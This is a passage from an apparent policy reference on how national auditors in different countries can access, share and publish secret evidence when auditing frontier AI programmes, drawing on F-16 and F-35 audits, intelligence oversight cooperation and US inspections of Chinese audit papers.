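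GAO's *Contract Pricing* (1996) is addressed to the heads of the four European offices. The American auditors read the proprietary records and reported their findings without publishing the confidential data. The European governments had received a written certificate that Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, was charging them the same overhead and labour rates as the US government, but the company had used special, higher rates, which added $8 million to the price. On the same day, the Air Force had agreed two other contracts with Lockheed Martin at the lower rates. A second company, Northrop Grumman, had charged $1.4 million more than it would have at the correct American rates.

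The total of $9.4 million was just over 1% of the two contracts. GAO accepted that the officer had signed the certificate in good faith. The Air Force argued that the special rates were in the Europeans' interest and that Lockheed Martin would never have accepted the lower ones. Lockheed Martin said the Europeans had benefited, because a new rate agreement negotiated shortly afterwards set even higher rates. Northrop Grumman said that no one had told it, in the request for proposals or the contract, to use the same rates as for American customers. The governments had made a promise to one another but had not passed it on to the company that set the price.

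The European offices had wanted the 1993 revision to protect their rights, but decided that it had weakened them. The committee of governments that steered the programme complained that the auditors ignored the programme's success in cost, delivery and performance. GAO told the Europeans in October 1996 that it considered the prices fair and reasonable overall. So the refused records did not conceal a scandal. But the certificate was wrong, and the Europeans would not have learned this from the summary that the governments had accepted in place of the records.

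### The F-35 payments that nobody had audited

The United States developed the F-35 fighter, also called the Joint Strike Fighter, with eight partners: Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Turkey. Formally, their auditors were better placed than the auditors of the F-16 programme. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003) describes a framework agreement, a supplement for each partner, and another document on financial procedures, including auditing. The partners also had their own staff inside the American programme office, with access to programme information and contractors' data.

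Two manufacturers, Lockheed Martin and Pratt & Whitney, send their invoices to the programme office in the Department of Defense. The office divides each bill among the countries and asks them to pay. The Netherlands had agreed to contribute up to €1.76 billion to the programme as a partner and planned to spend another €4.5 billion on 37 aircraft.

For years Dutch officials believed they could not check these bills. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, the defence ministry's project team said it had to trust the information from Washington. The Dutch government's internal auditors attached a disclaimer to every progress report, saying they could not vouch for the American figures. They acknowledged that the agreements gave the partners a formal right to investigate, but thought it was of limited use in practice.

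The Court of Audit gives the rest of the account in *Financiële processen JSF* (2018), published under its Dutch name, Algemene Rekenkamer. The partners' audit offices held a yearly conference, as those of the F-16 countries had. At the 2016 meeting they learned that the Inspector General of the Department of Defense did not audit the F-35 payments. He had assumed that GAO did, because Congress had specially assigned it to study the programme. GAO had examined the F-35 every year, but not the payments.

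The Court of Audit called this an "audit gap". Several auditors had the power to examine the F-35 programme, but each had either assumed that someone else was doing the work or believed that it was impossible. When the Dutch auditors reread the agreements, they found that the partners' national audit offices were entitled to all the information they needed for their duties at home, but that none had ever used that right. The gap in the invented parallel audit was different, because no auditor there had the power to examine the contractor's copy of the weights in country C.

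In 2017 the Dutch and Norwegian offices used it together. After six months of preparation, two auditors from each country spent a week at the programme office in Washington. They examined whether the partners could rely on the manufacturers' invoices and whether the office divided the costs correctly. They could not apply all nine countries' accounting rules, so they used American standards for the American part of the work. Each office then examined its own defence ministry and published its own report, which makes this a coordinated audit as this reference uses the term.

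The auditors' visit had an effect before it began. The programme office had kept its financial procedures in a few slide presentations until 2015, when it started to write a handbook. Between 1 and 12 June 2017, just before the auditors arrived, it more than doubled the length of the handbook's chapter on processing invoices and requests for payment.

In Washington the auditors could see most of the documents they wanted, but not the reports by the American contract auditors who checked the manufacturers' invoices. The programme office had shared those reports only with the American armed forces because the reports contained the companies' proprietary information. Lockheed Martin and Pratt & Whitney were not parties to the agreements between governments, so those agreements could not serve as the companies' permission to share the information.

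Each company had signed a non-disclosure agreement with the eight partners' defence ministries, and the auditors persuaded the programme office that this entitled the ministries to see the reports. But the agreements listed the people who could receive the information, and the list did not include the national audit offices that were supposed to check the ministries. The Dutch minister negotiated new terms with the companies in late 2017. The Algemene Rekenkamer read the reports in the summer of 2018, about a year after the visit, but never saw the working papers behind them.

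Norway's defence ministry had not secured new terms by the time the Dutch finished. The Norwegian audit office, Riksrevisjonen, reported in *Revisjonsberetning for Forsvarsmateriell 2018* (2019) that it had seen only parts of the American reports, which made it difficult to gather enough evidence. The Dutch office carried out the same audit in the same building but got much better evidence because its minister had renegotiated a contract.

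The Dutch auditors were satisfied that the American checks on the invoices met American standards. The division of costs was less reliable. A country's share of the development costs depends on how many aircraft it plans to buy, so the Dutch share fell from about 2.7% to 1.2% when the Netherlands reduced its plan from 85 aircraft to 37. The costs of the aircraft depend on what each country ordered, including individual items such as a brake parachute, and staff at the programme office did many of the calculations by hand.

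*Financial Processes for the JSF* (2018), an English summary by the Netherlands Court of Audit, reports that the Dutch corrected 59 errors in 838 payment requests between January 2017 and June 2018. The largest error would have overcharged the Netherlands by $6.3 million. The full Dutch report shows who made the errors and who noticed them.

| | Who made the error | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| American programme office | 45 | 3 |
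| Manufacturers | 2 | 1 |
| Dutch officials | 12 | 55 |

A single financial controller at the Dutch embassy in Washington found 47 of the 59 errors. The figures cover only detected errors in Dutch payments, but they suggest that the programme office was poor at finding its own mistakes and depended on partners to check their own payments. A partner with a less careful embassy might have paid the wrong amount without knowing.

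The Court of Audit described the visit as the first audit by foreign audit offices at the US Department of Defense. It was the first such audit of the F-35's financial processes, but the Court seems to have overlooked that European auditors, including the Dutch office, examined the Air Force's management of the F-16 in 1979 and 1980. In a later report on the lessons of the F-35, the Algemene Rekenkamer (2019) observes that people often regard large defence projects as unique when they have a lot in common.

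### What the contracts should say

In 1997, the F-16 auditors recommended that future partners write audit rights into both the agreement between governments and the prime contract with the main supplier. They also wanted defence ministries to take legal advice before signing. The F-35 partners followed half of the advice on audit rights. Their agreements gave auditors clear rights over the programme office, but the manufacturers had not signed them. After the 2018 audit, the Court of Audit again asked for international agreements to state its access explicitly.

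An AI programme has more contracts, so there are more places where an audit right can be lost. When a developer promises a government audit rights, its contracts with the data centre, the cloud operator and the testing contractor need a matching clause, and so do their contracts with their own suppliers. OpenEuroLLM's grant terms already work this way. Without such clauses, a cloud operator could say, as Northrop Grumman did and perhaps truthfully, that nobody had told it.

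| What went wrong | Clause for an AI programme |
|---|---|
| F-16: the governments' agreement did not bind the contractor | Repeat the audit right in every contract down the chain |
| F-16: the contractor classed the price records as proprietary | List the records that auditors may read, whatever the company calls them |
| F-35: the non-disclosure agreements left out the audit offices | Name the auditors who may receive confidential records |
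| F-35: the Dutch read the reports a year after their visit | Set a deadline for handing over records |
| F-16: the auditors did not know who was closing the contracts | Name one organisation that must know who holds each record |
| F-35: two American auditors left the payments to each other | Name a lead auditor who lists what each auditor will examine |
| F-16: American rules changed during the programme | Keep the audit right in force when rules, owners or operators change |

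The clause on confidential records would probably be the easiest to add. Developers already sign non-disclosure agreements with testers and customers, and naming a few auditors in them at the start takes almost no extra work. The Dutch minister needed a new round of negotiations to get the same result. Such a clause cannot override laws on state secrets, though, and an auditor without a security clearance may still be denied access.

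The record-holder could keep an index instead of storing every record. The index might show, for example, that the cloud operator in B has the usage logs for March and will delete them after two years, and who can release them. The developer is the obvious candidate for record-holder, since it is the only organisation with a direct or indirect contract with everyone else. But a developer could leave an embarrassing record out of the index, so auditors would need to compare it with lists from the data centre and the contractor. Given the confusion over the F-16's contracts, the record-holder would also have to notify the auditors of every new site or supplier rather than leave them to discover one by chance.

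The lead auditor would keep a similar list of the audits themselves. A one-page list showing that no one had examined the payments would have exposed the F-35 gap years before 2016. Country A's regulator or a private firm could draw up such a list without directing anyone else's work, so even countries that insist on separate national audits could agree to it. They would learn about gaps from the list, but they would not get the single conclusion that a lead auditor with wider authority could give.

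The F-16 case also shows how much a lead auditor's access can help other auditors. The four European offices could not read the contractor's records, but GAO could, and it answered questions they had written. An auditor in D could send questions to an auditor in A in the same way. The arrangement relies on the goodwill of an auditor whose own work comes first. The Department of Defense's Inspector General had accepted requests from the F-16 auditors but became reluctant to take them after 1995 because of budget cuts.

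### When the country is not a customer

The fighter partners were governments that had bought aircraft, which gave them some influence, whereas an AI developer may owe a foreign government nothing. But the F-16 case shows that paying does not guarantee access. The European countries were the only buyers of the upgrade, and the Air Force still refused to give them the records. They discovered the problem after signing, when they had less bargaining power.

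Governments that buy AI services could copy the fighter auditors' remedies most directly. A health ministry in D that wants the developer's model for its hospitals could make an audit clause a condition of the purchase. But a normal service contract covers only the service, so the clause would have to extend to the training logs, the security of the weights and the contractor's tests. A developer with many larger customers might prefer to lose the sale than accept such terms. Several governments could improve their position by agreeing on the same clause and buying together.

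A host country may have more influence than a customer, because a developer or data centre company needs land, electricity and permits, and often wants a subsidy. Country B could refuse to connect the site to the grid until the property company and the cloud operator agree to accept its auditors. The Emirati government presumably had such influence over Stargate UAE, although a host that competes with its neighbours for investment may not want to use it. B's influence shrinks once the developer can move its work to another data centre, which is much easier than moving an aircraft factory.

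A government that gives a grant or invests can ask for audit rights in return, as the EU does. Commercial investors can ask too, but they want the information to protect their money and may not want to share bad news with a foreign auditor. A state fund such as Mubadala could pass information to public auditors, but it would also lose money if they found something serious.

The home country's auditors are a weaker substitute than GAO was for the F-16 partners. GAO had a right to examine the aircraft contracts because the US government had signed them, but it has no similar right to the records of a developer that trains a model with private money. The American centre that tests AI models mostly depends on developers' consent, so it might need a developer's permission before helping a foreign government.

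The auditors also need to find out different things. Most of the fighter audits were about money, and a payment request is either right or wrong. The embassy controller in Washington could find dozens of errors by comparing each request with the orders and invoices. A ministry that buys an AI service can check its bill in the same way, but the bill will not show whether the contractor in C deleted its copy of the weights. An auditor has to enter someone else's premises to check that, so an audit clause is both more valuable and harder to obtain for AI than it was in the F-35 programme.

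Speed also matters more in AI audits. The Dutch auditors waited about a year for the American reports, which was tolerable because the aircraft and the contracts had changed little. Frontier models change much faster, so an AI audit clause would need to guarantee the records within weeks and require companies to preserve logs they might otherwise delete.

In the invented programme, Country D has users but no other role. If its government buys nothing from the developer and hosts no data centre, it has no contract to add a clause to. It could ask A or B to give D's regulator a right to the auditors' findings in their own contracts. Many legal systems allow a contract to give rights to an outsider. A and B might agree if D offered something useful in return, such as reports of incidents among its users. If they refused, D would have to rely on its own laws and on how much the developer wanted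 to keep selling there.

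## What secrecy lets auditors see, exchange and publish

A contract may let an auditor read a record without settling what the auditor can do with it. The audit office in country B might lawfully read a data centre's logs but commit a crime by describing them to a colleague in country A. How much auditors can share depends on why the record is secret.

### State secrets, trade secrets and help for attackers

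A state secret is information a government has classified under its secrecy law. An auditor normally must have a security clearance and need the information for their work to see it, and may go to prison for revealing it. A trade secret is information valuable to a company because its competitors don't have it, such as a training method or a price. The company can agree to release it, and a law or contract can sometimes oblige it to. Security-sensitive information is information that would help an attacker, whoever releases it. Model weights are the most important example in AI. Other examples are the layout of a data centre's network and the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

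A single file can be secret for all of these reasons. In a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, a government may have classified the questions, the developer may regard the model's reasoning as a trade secret, and the answers may be dangerous in themselves.

| | Seeing it | Exchanging it with foreign colleagues | Publishing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State secret | Needs a clearance and a work reason | Needs a legal basis, and often the consent of the government that supplied it | Usually a crime unless the government declassifies it |
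| Trade secret | Needs the company's consent, or a law or contract that overrides it | Needs consent, or a law that allows the transfer | May make the auditor liable for the company's losses |
| Security-sensitive information | Possible under controlled conditions | Each copy gives a thief another place to look | Unsafe even if the owner agrees |

An auditor can describe a security flaw once the developer has repaired it, but a model's weights remain worth stealing for as long as the model is useful. Seeing and exchanging also overlap more than the table suggests. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, so a visiting auditor might need a licence to see it.

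In the F-16 case, the European auditors could not see any of the price data because of trade secrecy. Intelligence overseers, by contrast, can usually see a great deal in their own countries but can tell their foreign colleagues almost nothing.

### Five intelligence overseers investigate the same subject

An intelligence oversight body is an independent authority that checks whether its country's intelligence services obey the law. These services exchange information with foreign partners every day, but each oversight body can examine only its own country's part in the exchange. In 2015, the oversight bodies of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland began a joint project to find out how much this limit affected their oversight.

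They chose one subject, the exchange of data on foreign terrorist fighters, people who had gone abroad to join groups such as ISIS. Each body investigated its own country's services at about the same time and under its own law. They met regularly to compare methods, discuss legal problems and combine their conclusions. This was in effect a parallel audit, though they did not call it one. The Dutch body, CTIVD, published its national report in March 2018, and the five published their common findings that November in a joint statement, *Strengthening oversight of international data exchange between intelligence and security services*.

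The five overseers exchanged no classified information. None had an explicit legal right to exchange data with another overseer, and each had to follow its own country's secrecy rules, so they could not discuss even what all of them already knew. For example, if the five services had signed an agreement with one another, each overseer might have read it in its own country, but the overseers could not discuss its contents when they met. They also found that information that was public in one country could be confidential in another.

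This made it hard to tell whether anyone was checking the other end of an exchange. Some overseers may review only data about their own citizens or residents. If a service sends data about a foreigner, and the receiving country's overseer also has limited powers, perhaps nobody can examine the whole transfer. The five called this risk an "oversight gap", which is similar to an audit gap in AI.

Intelligence services also customarily follow the third-party rule, which bars a service from passing on information it receives without the supplier's permission. The rule protects sources and makes partners more willing to share. But if the services count their overseer as a third party, it can prevent the overseer from seeing foreign material in its own country's files. *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation*, a survey of practice in the European Union, found that Belgium, the Netherlands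 and Sweden did not count their overseers as third parties. An AI audit agreement would need a similar provision for auditors, so that a data centre company could not withhold the developer's files from them merely because the files came from abroad.

At a minimum, the five overseers wanted to be able to discuss the agreements between their services. The next step would be to share information that the services had already exchanged. They argued that once the services had exchanged the data, oversight did not need to lag behind. CTIVD later told the Dutch government that it had a narrower rule in mind, covering only information that every overseer involved already held through its own work.

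The same rule would be useful in the invented programme. The contractor in country C has sent a test report to the developer in A, and the data centre in B has sent the developer its bills. If the auditors at both ends already had copies of these documents, they could discuss them and investigate the missing 20 million chip-hours together. They could not discuss the contractor's raw results or the data centre's door logs, because nobody had sent those abroad. The rule would not help much against a developer that was hiding a training run, because the developer is unlikely to have sent its partners accurate papers about the run.

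### Eight years of waiting for a change in the law

In *Strengthening oversight* (2018), Britain's overseer, IPCO, welcomed the statement, and IPCO joined the group the following year. In March 2019, however, the Dutch interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren, declined to change the law and explained why in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2019).

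She agreed that someone should be able to check international data exchanges, but objected that a change in Dutch law would free only the Dutch overseer to speak. Its foreign colleagues would still be bound by their own secrecy laws. She also thought the gap came mainly from differences in national oversight, since not every overseer could investigate international cooperation as CTIVD could. She further objected that parliament could hold a minister fully responsible if a secret leaked after a Dutch service had shared it, whereas ministers had only limited responsibility for CTIVD because it was independent. She preferred that the services include oversight in their agreements with one another.

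Several countries could answer her first objection by changing their laws together. Her objection about accountability is harder to answer and would also apply to AI. A minister who allowed a regulator to send a developer's secrets abroad would be accountable for a leak without controlling the regulator. CTIVD's narrower rule reduces this risk because each overseer would already have the information, but their conversations or messages could still leak.

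Writing in about:intel in late 2019, someone with 25 years' experience of Belgian oversight called the results of cooperation between overseers "rather meagre". The only visible products were some conferences and statements. The writer noted that the success of such contacts is hard to measure, and still thought cooperation was essential because overseers in small countries could not keep up with the technology alone.

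The group did become more organised. According to *International cooperation between oversight bodies*, a page from the Belgian overseer Committee R/I, six bodies adopted a charter in December 2019. Two Swedish bodies joined in 2022 and a Canadian one in November 2025. The chairs now meet once a year and the staff twice. But the current charter of the Intelligence Oversight Working Group (2025) is not legally binding and lets members share information only within their national laws. Under the charter, agreements between the intelligence services may also determine what the overseers can share. This resembles the minister's preferred solution. Its obvious weakness is that the organisations under scrutiny can help decide what their overseers may tell one another.

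CTIVD (2025) told parliament in a December 2025 letter that overseers still could not communicate about what happened to data after it crossed a border, and asked for the new Dutch intelligence law to fix this. Its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), confirmed that national overseers carried out no joint oversight and could not discuss state secrets when they met. A draft of the new law went out for consultation in late August 2026, shortly before the debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2026), but the overseers still did not have permission to discuss state secrets with each other, almost eight years after the joint statement.

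Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data protection convention, might eventually help because it requires oversight authorities to cooperate as far as necessary for their duties. The Netherlands has ratified it but Belgium has not, and it was not yet in force when CTIVD wrote its report. Even once it is in force, a general duty to cooperate may not override a national secrecy law.

Overseers in other countries can talk more freely. The oversight bodies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, whose intelligence services have cooperated closely since the 1940s, held both classified and unclassified discussions at their 2025 meeting, according to FIORC (2025). The British and Canadian bodies belong to both groups. Overseers can therefore discuss secret material across borders, but this seems to require more trust between governments than most countries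 in an AI programme would have. Auditors of AI should ask for permission to exchange information before an audit begins, because the European overseers asked afterwards and are still waiting.

### How auditors report on secret programmes

Auditors have found several ways to publish findings that involve secrets. Dutch law requires CTIVD to report in public as far as it can. In 2025 it completed two reports on the intelligence services' conduct in relation to a suspected leak of state secrets by staff of the national counterterrorism coordinator. In the public report on the civilian service, CTIVD said that the service had acted unlawfully in three respects, and it put the findings that would have revealed too much in a secret annex. A third report, on the service's treatment of one man, was entirely secret and went only to a parliamentary committee that meets in private. Before CTIVD publishes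 a report, the services and ministries can point out state secrets in the draft.

Audit offices use similar methods to audit spending and weapons. The president of the Netherlands Court of Audit checks the intelligence services' secret spending. Norway's audit office has written a classified report on the country's F-35 fighters. Auditors can write frankly in a classified report, but a foreign auditor may not learn even its main conclusion.

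GAO, the American audit office, often publishes versions of its reports with the sensitive details removed. In 2018 it reported that military testers had found serious cybersecurity weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems they had tested during development between 2012 and 2017. In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Readers learned that the problem was common and severe, but not which weapons had it. This kept attackers from getting a list of targets, but it also left allies that had bought American weapons unable to tell whether theirs were affected.

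Leaving out names would work less well in AI. It can conceal which of thirty weapons is the weakest, but it would conceal little in a report on four frontier developers and could not conceal the subject of an audit of one programme. The auditor would instead have to leave out the details of the weakness, or wait to publish until the developer had fixed it.

Governments can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. In the 1970s Britain improved the warheads of its Polaris nuclear missiles in a secret project called Chevaline. Its estimated cost rose from £175 million to about £1 billion, and Parliament did not learn the total until 1980. The warhead's design was a legitimate secret, but an enemy would have gained very little from learning about the overspending. An AI auditor should ask the government to justify each deletion from a report separately, because a sentence about a missed safety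 deadline may appear next to one about network security.

The International Board of Auditors for NATO is a multinational body that handles classified material. Its members usually come from national audit offices and answer to the alliance's governing council. They audit NATO's own bodies and jointly funded spending, and NATO's member governments decide together what to publish. Their work is easier than auditing a frontier developer, because the governments own the programmes and share a system for protecting secrets. NATO countries' audit offices met in May 2026, and such meetings can help auditors compare methods, but NATO membership does not entitle a country's audit office to read an ally's classified files.

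The agreements private auditors sign determine what they can see and publish. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it received some sensitive information about the model, including its intermediate reasoning. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition in the report, so readers were at least warned. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is better on this point, because it does not allow Anthropic to delete a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

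Even in a heavily redacted report, auditors of an AI developer can disclose a good deal without helping a thief find the model's weights. They can state which standard they used, how much assurance their conclusion gives, and what kinds of evidence they did not see. They can also state how many findings they withheld, what kind of secrecy was the reason, and who insisted on withholding them.

### American inspectors and Chinese audit papers

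The longest dispute over secret audit evidence concerned ordinary company accounts. American investors can buy shares in Chinese companies such as Alibaba, whose auditors are in mainland China or Hong Kong. Since 2002, American law has required any firm that audits a company listed in the United States to accept inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The inspectors read the auditor's working papers to check whether the evidence supports the firm's audit opinion.

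China refused for years, arguing that the papers might contain state secrets and that foreign inspections would infringe its sovereignty. Rules from 2009 required working papers to stay in China and Chinese regulators to lead any inspection there. Accounting firms therefore could not comply with both Chinese law and US demands for papers. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) demanded papers on Longtop, a Chinese software company suspected of fraud, Deloitte's Chinese firm replied that handing them over would break Chinese law.

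American regulators first tried punishing the firms. In January 2014 a judge at the SEC ordered a six-month suspension of the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks. The suspension never took effect, and in 2015 each firm settled for $500,000. A 2013 agreement between the two countries covered sharing papers in enforcement cases, but it did not allow regular inspections, and the American board complained that it received little.

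In 2020 the Chinese coffee chain Luckin, which was listed in New York, admitted that staff had invented sales worth about $300 million. That December the United States passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the board could not fully inspect its auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the board formally found that it could not inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, which put about 200 companies at risk of losing their American investors.

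The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. According to the American board, it could choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting China, see working papers with nothing removed, and interview anyone involved. For some material, such as personal data, inspectors could view the full text but not take it away. China's securities regulator described the agreement differently, saying that the Americans would obtain the papers through Chinese authorities, who would also take part in the interviews. These differing accounts allowed each government to tell its own public that it had protected an important principle.

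More than 30 American staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting eight audits, four by KPMG's mainland firm and four by PwC's Hong Kong firm. Seven had serious deficiencies, meaning the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, although the companies' accounts were not necessarily wrong. Investors had relied on these firms for years while no American inspector could check them. In December 2022 the board withdrew its finding that it lacked access. A year later it fined PwC's Chinese and Hong Kong firms $7 million after more than 1,000 staff had shared answers to internal training tests.

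The board continued its inspections in 2023 and 2024, and China dropped its requirement that Chinese regulators lead them. The threat of a trading ban remains, because the board can make a new finding as soon as China obstructs an inspection, and Congress has shortened the period before a ban from three years to two.

The timing strongly suggests that the threat of a ban produced the agreement. Negotiations, subpoenas and fines had achieved little in more than a decade, but China agreed to full inspections within 20 months of the new law. Earlier penalties had fallen on accountants who could not obey both countries. The ban would have hurt Chinese companies directly, and only the Chinese government could prevent it, by changing its position.

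China may also have protected its most sensitive papers by taking some state-owned companies off American exchanges. Two weeks before the agreement, five large ones, including the oil company PetroChina, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave other reasons, but their departure meant that American inspectors would eventually have no right to inspect their auditors' papers. An AI developer with government contracts could similarly withdraw its most secret model from a foreign market and submit only its public models for audit.

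The Chinese audit papers were also easier to share than AI evidence would be. They described past transactions, and an inspector could read them without being able to copy the company's business. The American inspectors mostly wanted to know whether other auditors had done their work, while an AI auditor may need to run the model itself, which is the valuable asset.

### Examining a model without taking a copy

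Auditors rarely need their own copy of what they examine. The simplest alternative is to work at the developer's or data centre's premises, where they can read records on the company's computers and run their own tests. The model's weights stay where they are, and someone checks the auditors' notes for secrets before they leave. But the company sets up this access, so the auditors still need a way to confirm that it has shown them the right model and complete records.

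In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre near Banbury, England, to examine the security of its equipment for British telephone networks. Huawei employed the staff, but they held high-level British security clearances, and from 2014 a board led by a senior British cybersecurity official supervised their work. The staff could read Huawei's source code, which the company would not have published. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the staff could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks.

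An AI auditor could make the same mistake by testing one version of a model while customers used another. The digital fingerprint described earlier would reveal the mismatch, but it would not reveal a second, undeclared model.

Auditors may also need security clearances, because some of the secrets belong to the government rather than the developer. Since 2024, specialists at the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, have tested whether Anthropic's models reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic lacks some of the classified knowledge needed to judge the answers. The two organisations later built a filter that detects dangerous nuclear conversations. The agency supplied a list of warning signs that was safe to share, and tested the filter on invented conversations because Anthropic did not want to hand over real users' conversations.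 Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

In that project, each side kept its most sensitive material private, and the two still produced something both could use. But Anthropic has to trust the agency's judgement, and a foreign auditor would have to do the same. Security clearances from one country may also not be valid in another. Close allies often agree to recognise each other's clearances, but the United States and China would not.

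The strongest kind of controlled computing environment uses confidential computing, a chip feature that hides each side's material from the other. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has piloted it with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The pilot used GPT-2, a small model that anyone can download, in place of a secret one. It showed that the procedure could work, but not that it would be practical for a full audit of a frontier model.

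In a controlled environment, both sides approve the test in advance, which limits how far the auditor can follow up on the results. If a model scores badly on one group of questions, the auditor may want to read the answers, look inside the model and try something new, and each step may need a further agreement. An auditor looking for unexpected behaviour could therefore miss it, though the limits matter little to one who already knows what to measure.

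Auditors can also query a database without seeing the records. In a project under the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against extremist content online, outside researchers used OpenMined's software to study recommendation systems at LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion. A researcher writes a program using invented data in the same format as the real records. The company checks the program, runs it on the real records and returns only the result. An auditor in country A could use this method to get the developer's total chip-hours from the data centre in country B.

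Combining answers can reveal information that no single answer does. If an auditor asks for the chip-hours used by all of a data centre's customers and then for the total without one company, subtracting the second figure from the first gives that company's exact use. Systems can prevent this by limiting the questions or adding small random errors to the answers, though the errors might also hide a minor discrepancy. The auditor still can't tell whether the company left records out of the database.

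Researchers are working on mathematical proofs that would reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its weights and later prove that a particular answer came from the model with that fingerprint. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. That is far too slow for every answer from a large public service, but an auditor might check a few at random. The proof would not show whether the answer was safe or how the developer had trained the model.

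| Method | Experience by 2026 | What the auditor can't see or confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Work on site | Years of use for source code and defence records | Records or models that the company does not bring into the room |
| Cleared staff | In use for nuclear tests of AI models | Colleagues without the same clearance can't check the judgement |
| Confidential computing | Pilot with a small public model | Anything outside the agreed test |
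| Answers without raw data | Projects with online platforms | Individual records, and whether the database is complete |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Research systems | Whether the model is safe, and how the developer trained it |

These methods work best together. An auditor could take fingerprints on site, run the most sensitive tests in a confidential computing environment, and afterwards use occasional proofs to check that the developer had not changed the model.

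All of them leave the auditor with less evidence to keep. If the developer later disputes a finding, an auditor who took no copies may have only notes. A contract could require the developer to preserve the records in a sealed archive while the auditor keeps digital fingerprints of the files. A second auditor could then confirm that nobody had altered the files and repeat the analysis. If the auditors suspected that the developer might destroy the evidence, someone else would have to control the archive.

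### What to share, from methods to raw evidence

Auditors in different countries could agree on a scale of what they may share and move to a higher level only when a question requires it. The scale below starts with the least revealing material. The five overseers' proposal corresponds to level 5.

| Level | What auditors share | Who receives it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Methods and criteria | Any partner, including a rival country's auditors | Hold back live test questions |
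| 2 | What each auditor examined, and what each could not see | Everyone in the audit | Name the kind of secret, not its contents |
| 3 | Conclusions | Everyone in the audit, and the public where possible | State the level of assurance; hold back details of unrepaired weaknesses |
| 4 | Selected facts, such as totals, dates and fingerprints | Auditors who need them | Let the company object first; forbid onward sharing |
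| 5 | Documents that the audited organisations have already exchanged | Auditors who already hold them | Obtain legal permission before the audit |
| 6 | Raw evidence that a colleague inspects in place | Named auditors, with clearances if necessary | Take no copies |
| 7 | Copies of raw evidence | An auditor who cannot answer the question any other way | Encrypt them and set a date for deletion; never include model weights |

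The order is only a starting point, because sensitivity depends on content as well as form. The conclusion "The contractor's copy of the weights is poorly protected" might be more useful to a thief than a hundred pages of usage records. Auditors should therefore set each item's secrecy level by the harm it could do, and lower the level when the danger has passed.

Level 2 deserves more attention than it gets. The Dutch and Norwegian F-35 auditors saw different amounts of the same American reports, and a reader who didn't know this could have given their findings equal weight. An auditor can usually report a gap in what it saw without revealing the secret that caused it. If the law forbids this, the other auditors should assume that this part of the programme is unaudited.

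In the invented programme, the auditors could compare training records at level 4, using totals from the data centre in B. If the figures didn't match, they could discuss the bills at level 5, and an engineer from A could inspect the usage logs in B at level 6. The dates and model version of the contractor's tests would also be at level 4, while the raw results might stay in C. The auditors could compare most incident notices at level 5, since the developer had already sent them to D. They would probably not need to go above level 6 for the question about the weights, because an auditor can inspect locks and access logs without taking anything away.

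Close allies might agree to use all seven levels. The United States and China could begin with level 1, which would cover the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected. They might add a few facts from level 4 if both could check them without exposing a data centre's location. Before sharing anything, the partners would need a list of what each country treats as public, since the intelligence overseers discovered only after their project had begun that their countries differed on this.

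Urgent warnings should be exempt from the scheme. An auditor who finds exposed weights should be free to warn the developer immediately and tell the other auditors which site or account to cut off, without describing the flaw until it is fixed.

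## Whether auditors in different countries reach comparable findings

Being allowed to share a finding is of little use if the auditor who receives it interprets it differently. Suppose the auditor in country A reports that the developer's model refused 90% of dangerous requests, and the auditor in country D reports 70%. The model may be less safe in D's language, or the auditors may have tested different versions, translated the requests badly or disagreed about what counts as a refusal. Until they know the reason for the difference, neither government can make much use of the other's figure.

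Auditors in different countries may apply the same procedure to the same system, get about the same result, and still judge the risk differently because they disagree about whether that result is acceptable. For example, auditors in A and D might both find that a model completes 30% of a set of simulated cyberattacks. A's auditor might tolerate this because the developer filters public requests, while D's might not, because D's hospitals run old software.

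### Twelve audit offices and one questionnaire

The largest recent attempt by audit offices to ask the same questions about AI is the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) by EUROSAI, the European organisation of national audit offices. Israel's office led the work with the offices of Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. They worked from May 2024 to December 2025, and the common report came out in March 2026. They audited how ready governments are to use AI in their own work, not frontier development, so the project is useful here only as a test of whether auditors in 12 countries can produce comparable findings.

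The offices voted online to choose nine topics, including national strategy, budgets, computing infrastructure, information security and staff. The coordinators then turned the topics into more than 92 questions with yes-or-no, numerical or free-text answers. They sorted the free-text answers into common categories so they could compare them. For example, when offices explained why ministries don't share data, the coordinators put both lengthy approvals and weak enforcement powers under regulatory and governance constraints. The offices met ten times during the project and could comment on the full draft before publication.

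Some offices could not get answers to every question. All 12 said what kind of AI strategy their government had, but only five gave a breakdown of AI spending, and only six described how their government measured the success of its AI projects. A percentage in the report can therefore represent very few countries, since half of the governments in that last group is only three.

Only 45% of the governments that answered had a separate budget for AI. All nine that answered a question about staffing reported a shortage of AI experts in industry. 78% reported that AI had made the public sector more productive, but only 44% had a way to monitor and evaluate the results of their AI projects, so some of the reported gains were probably impressions rather than measurements.

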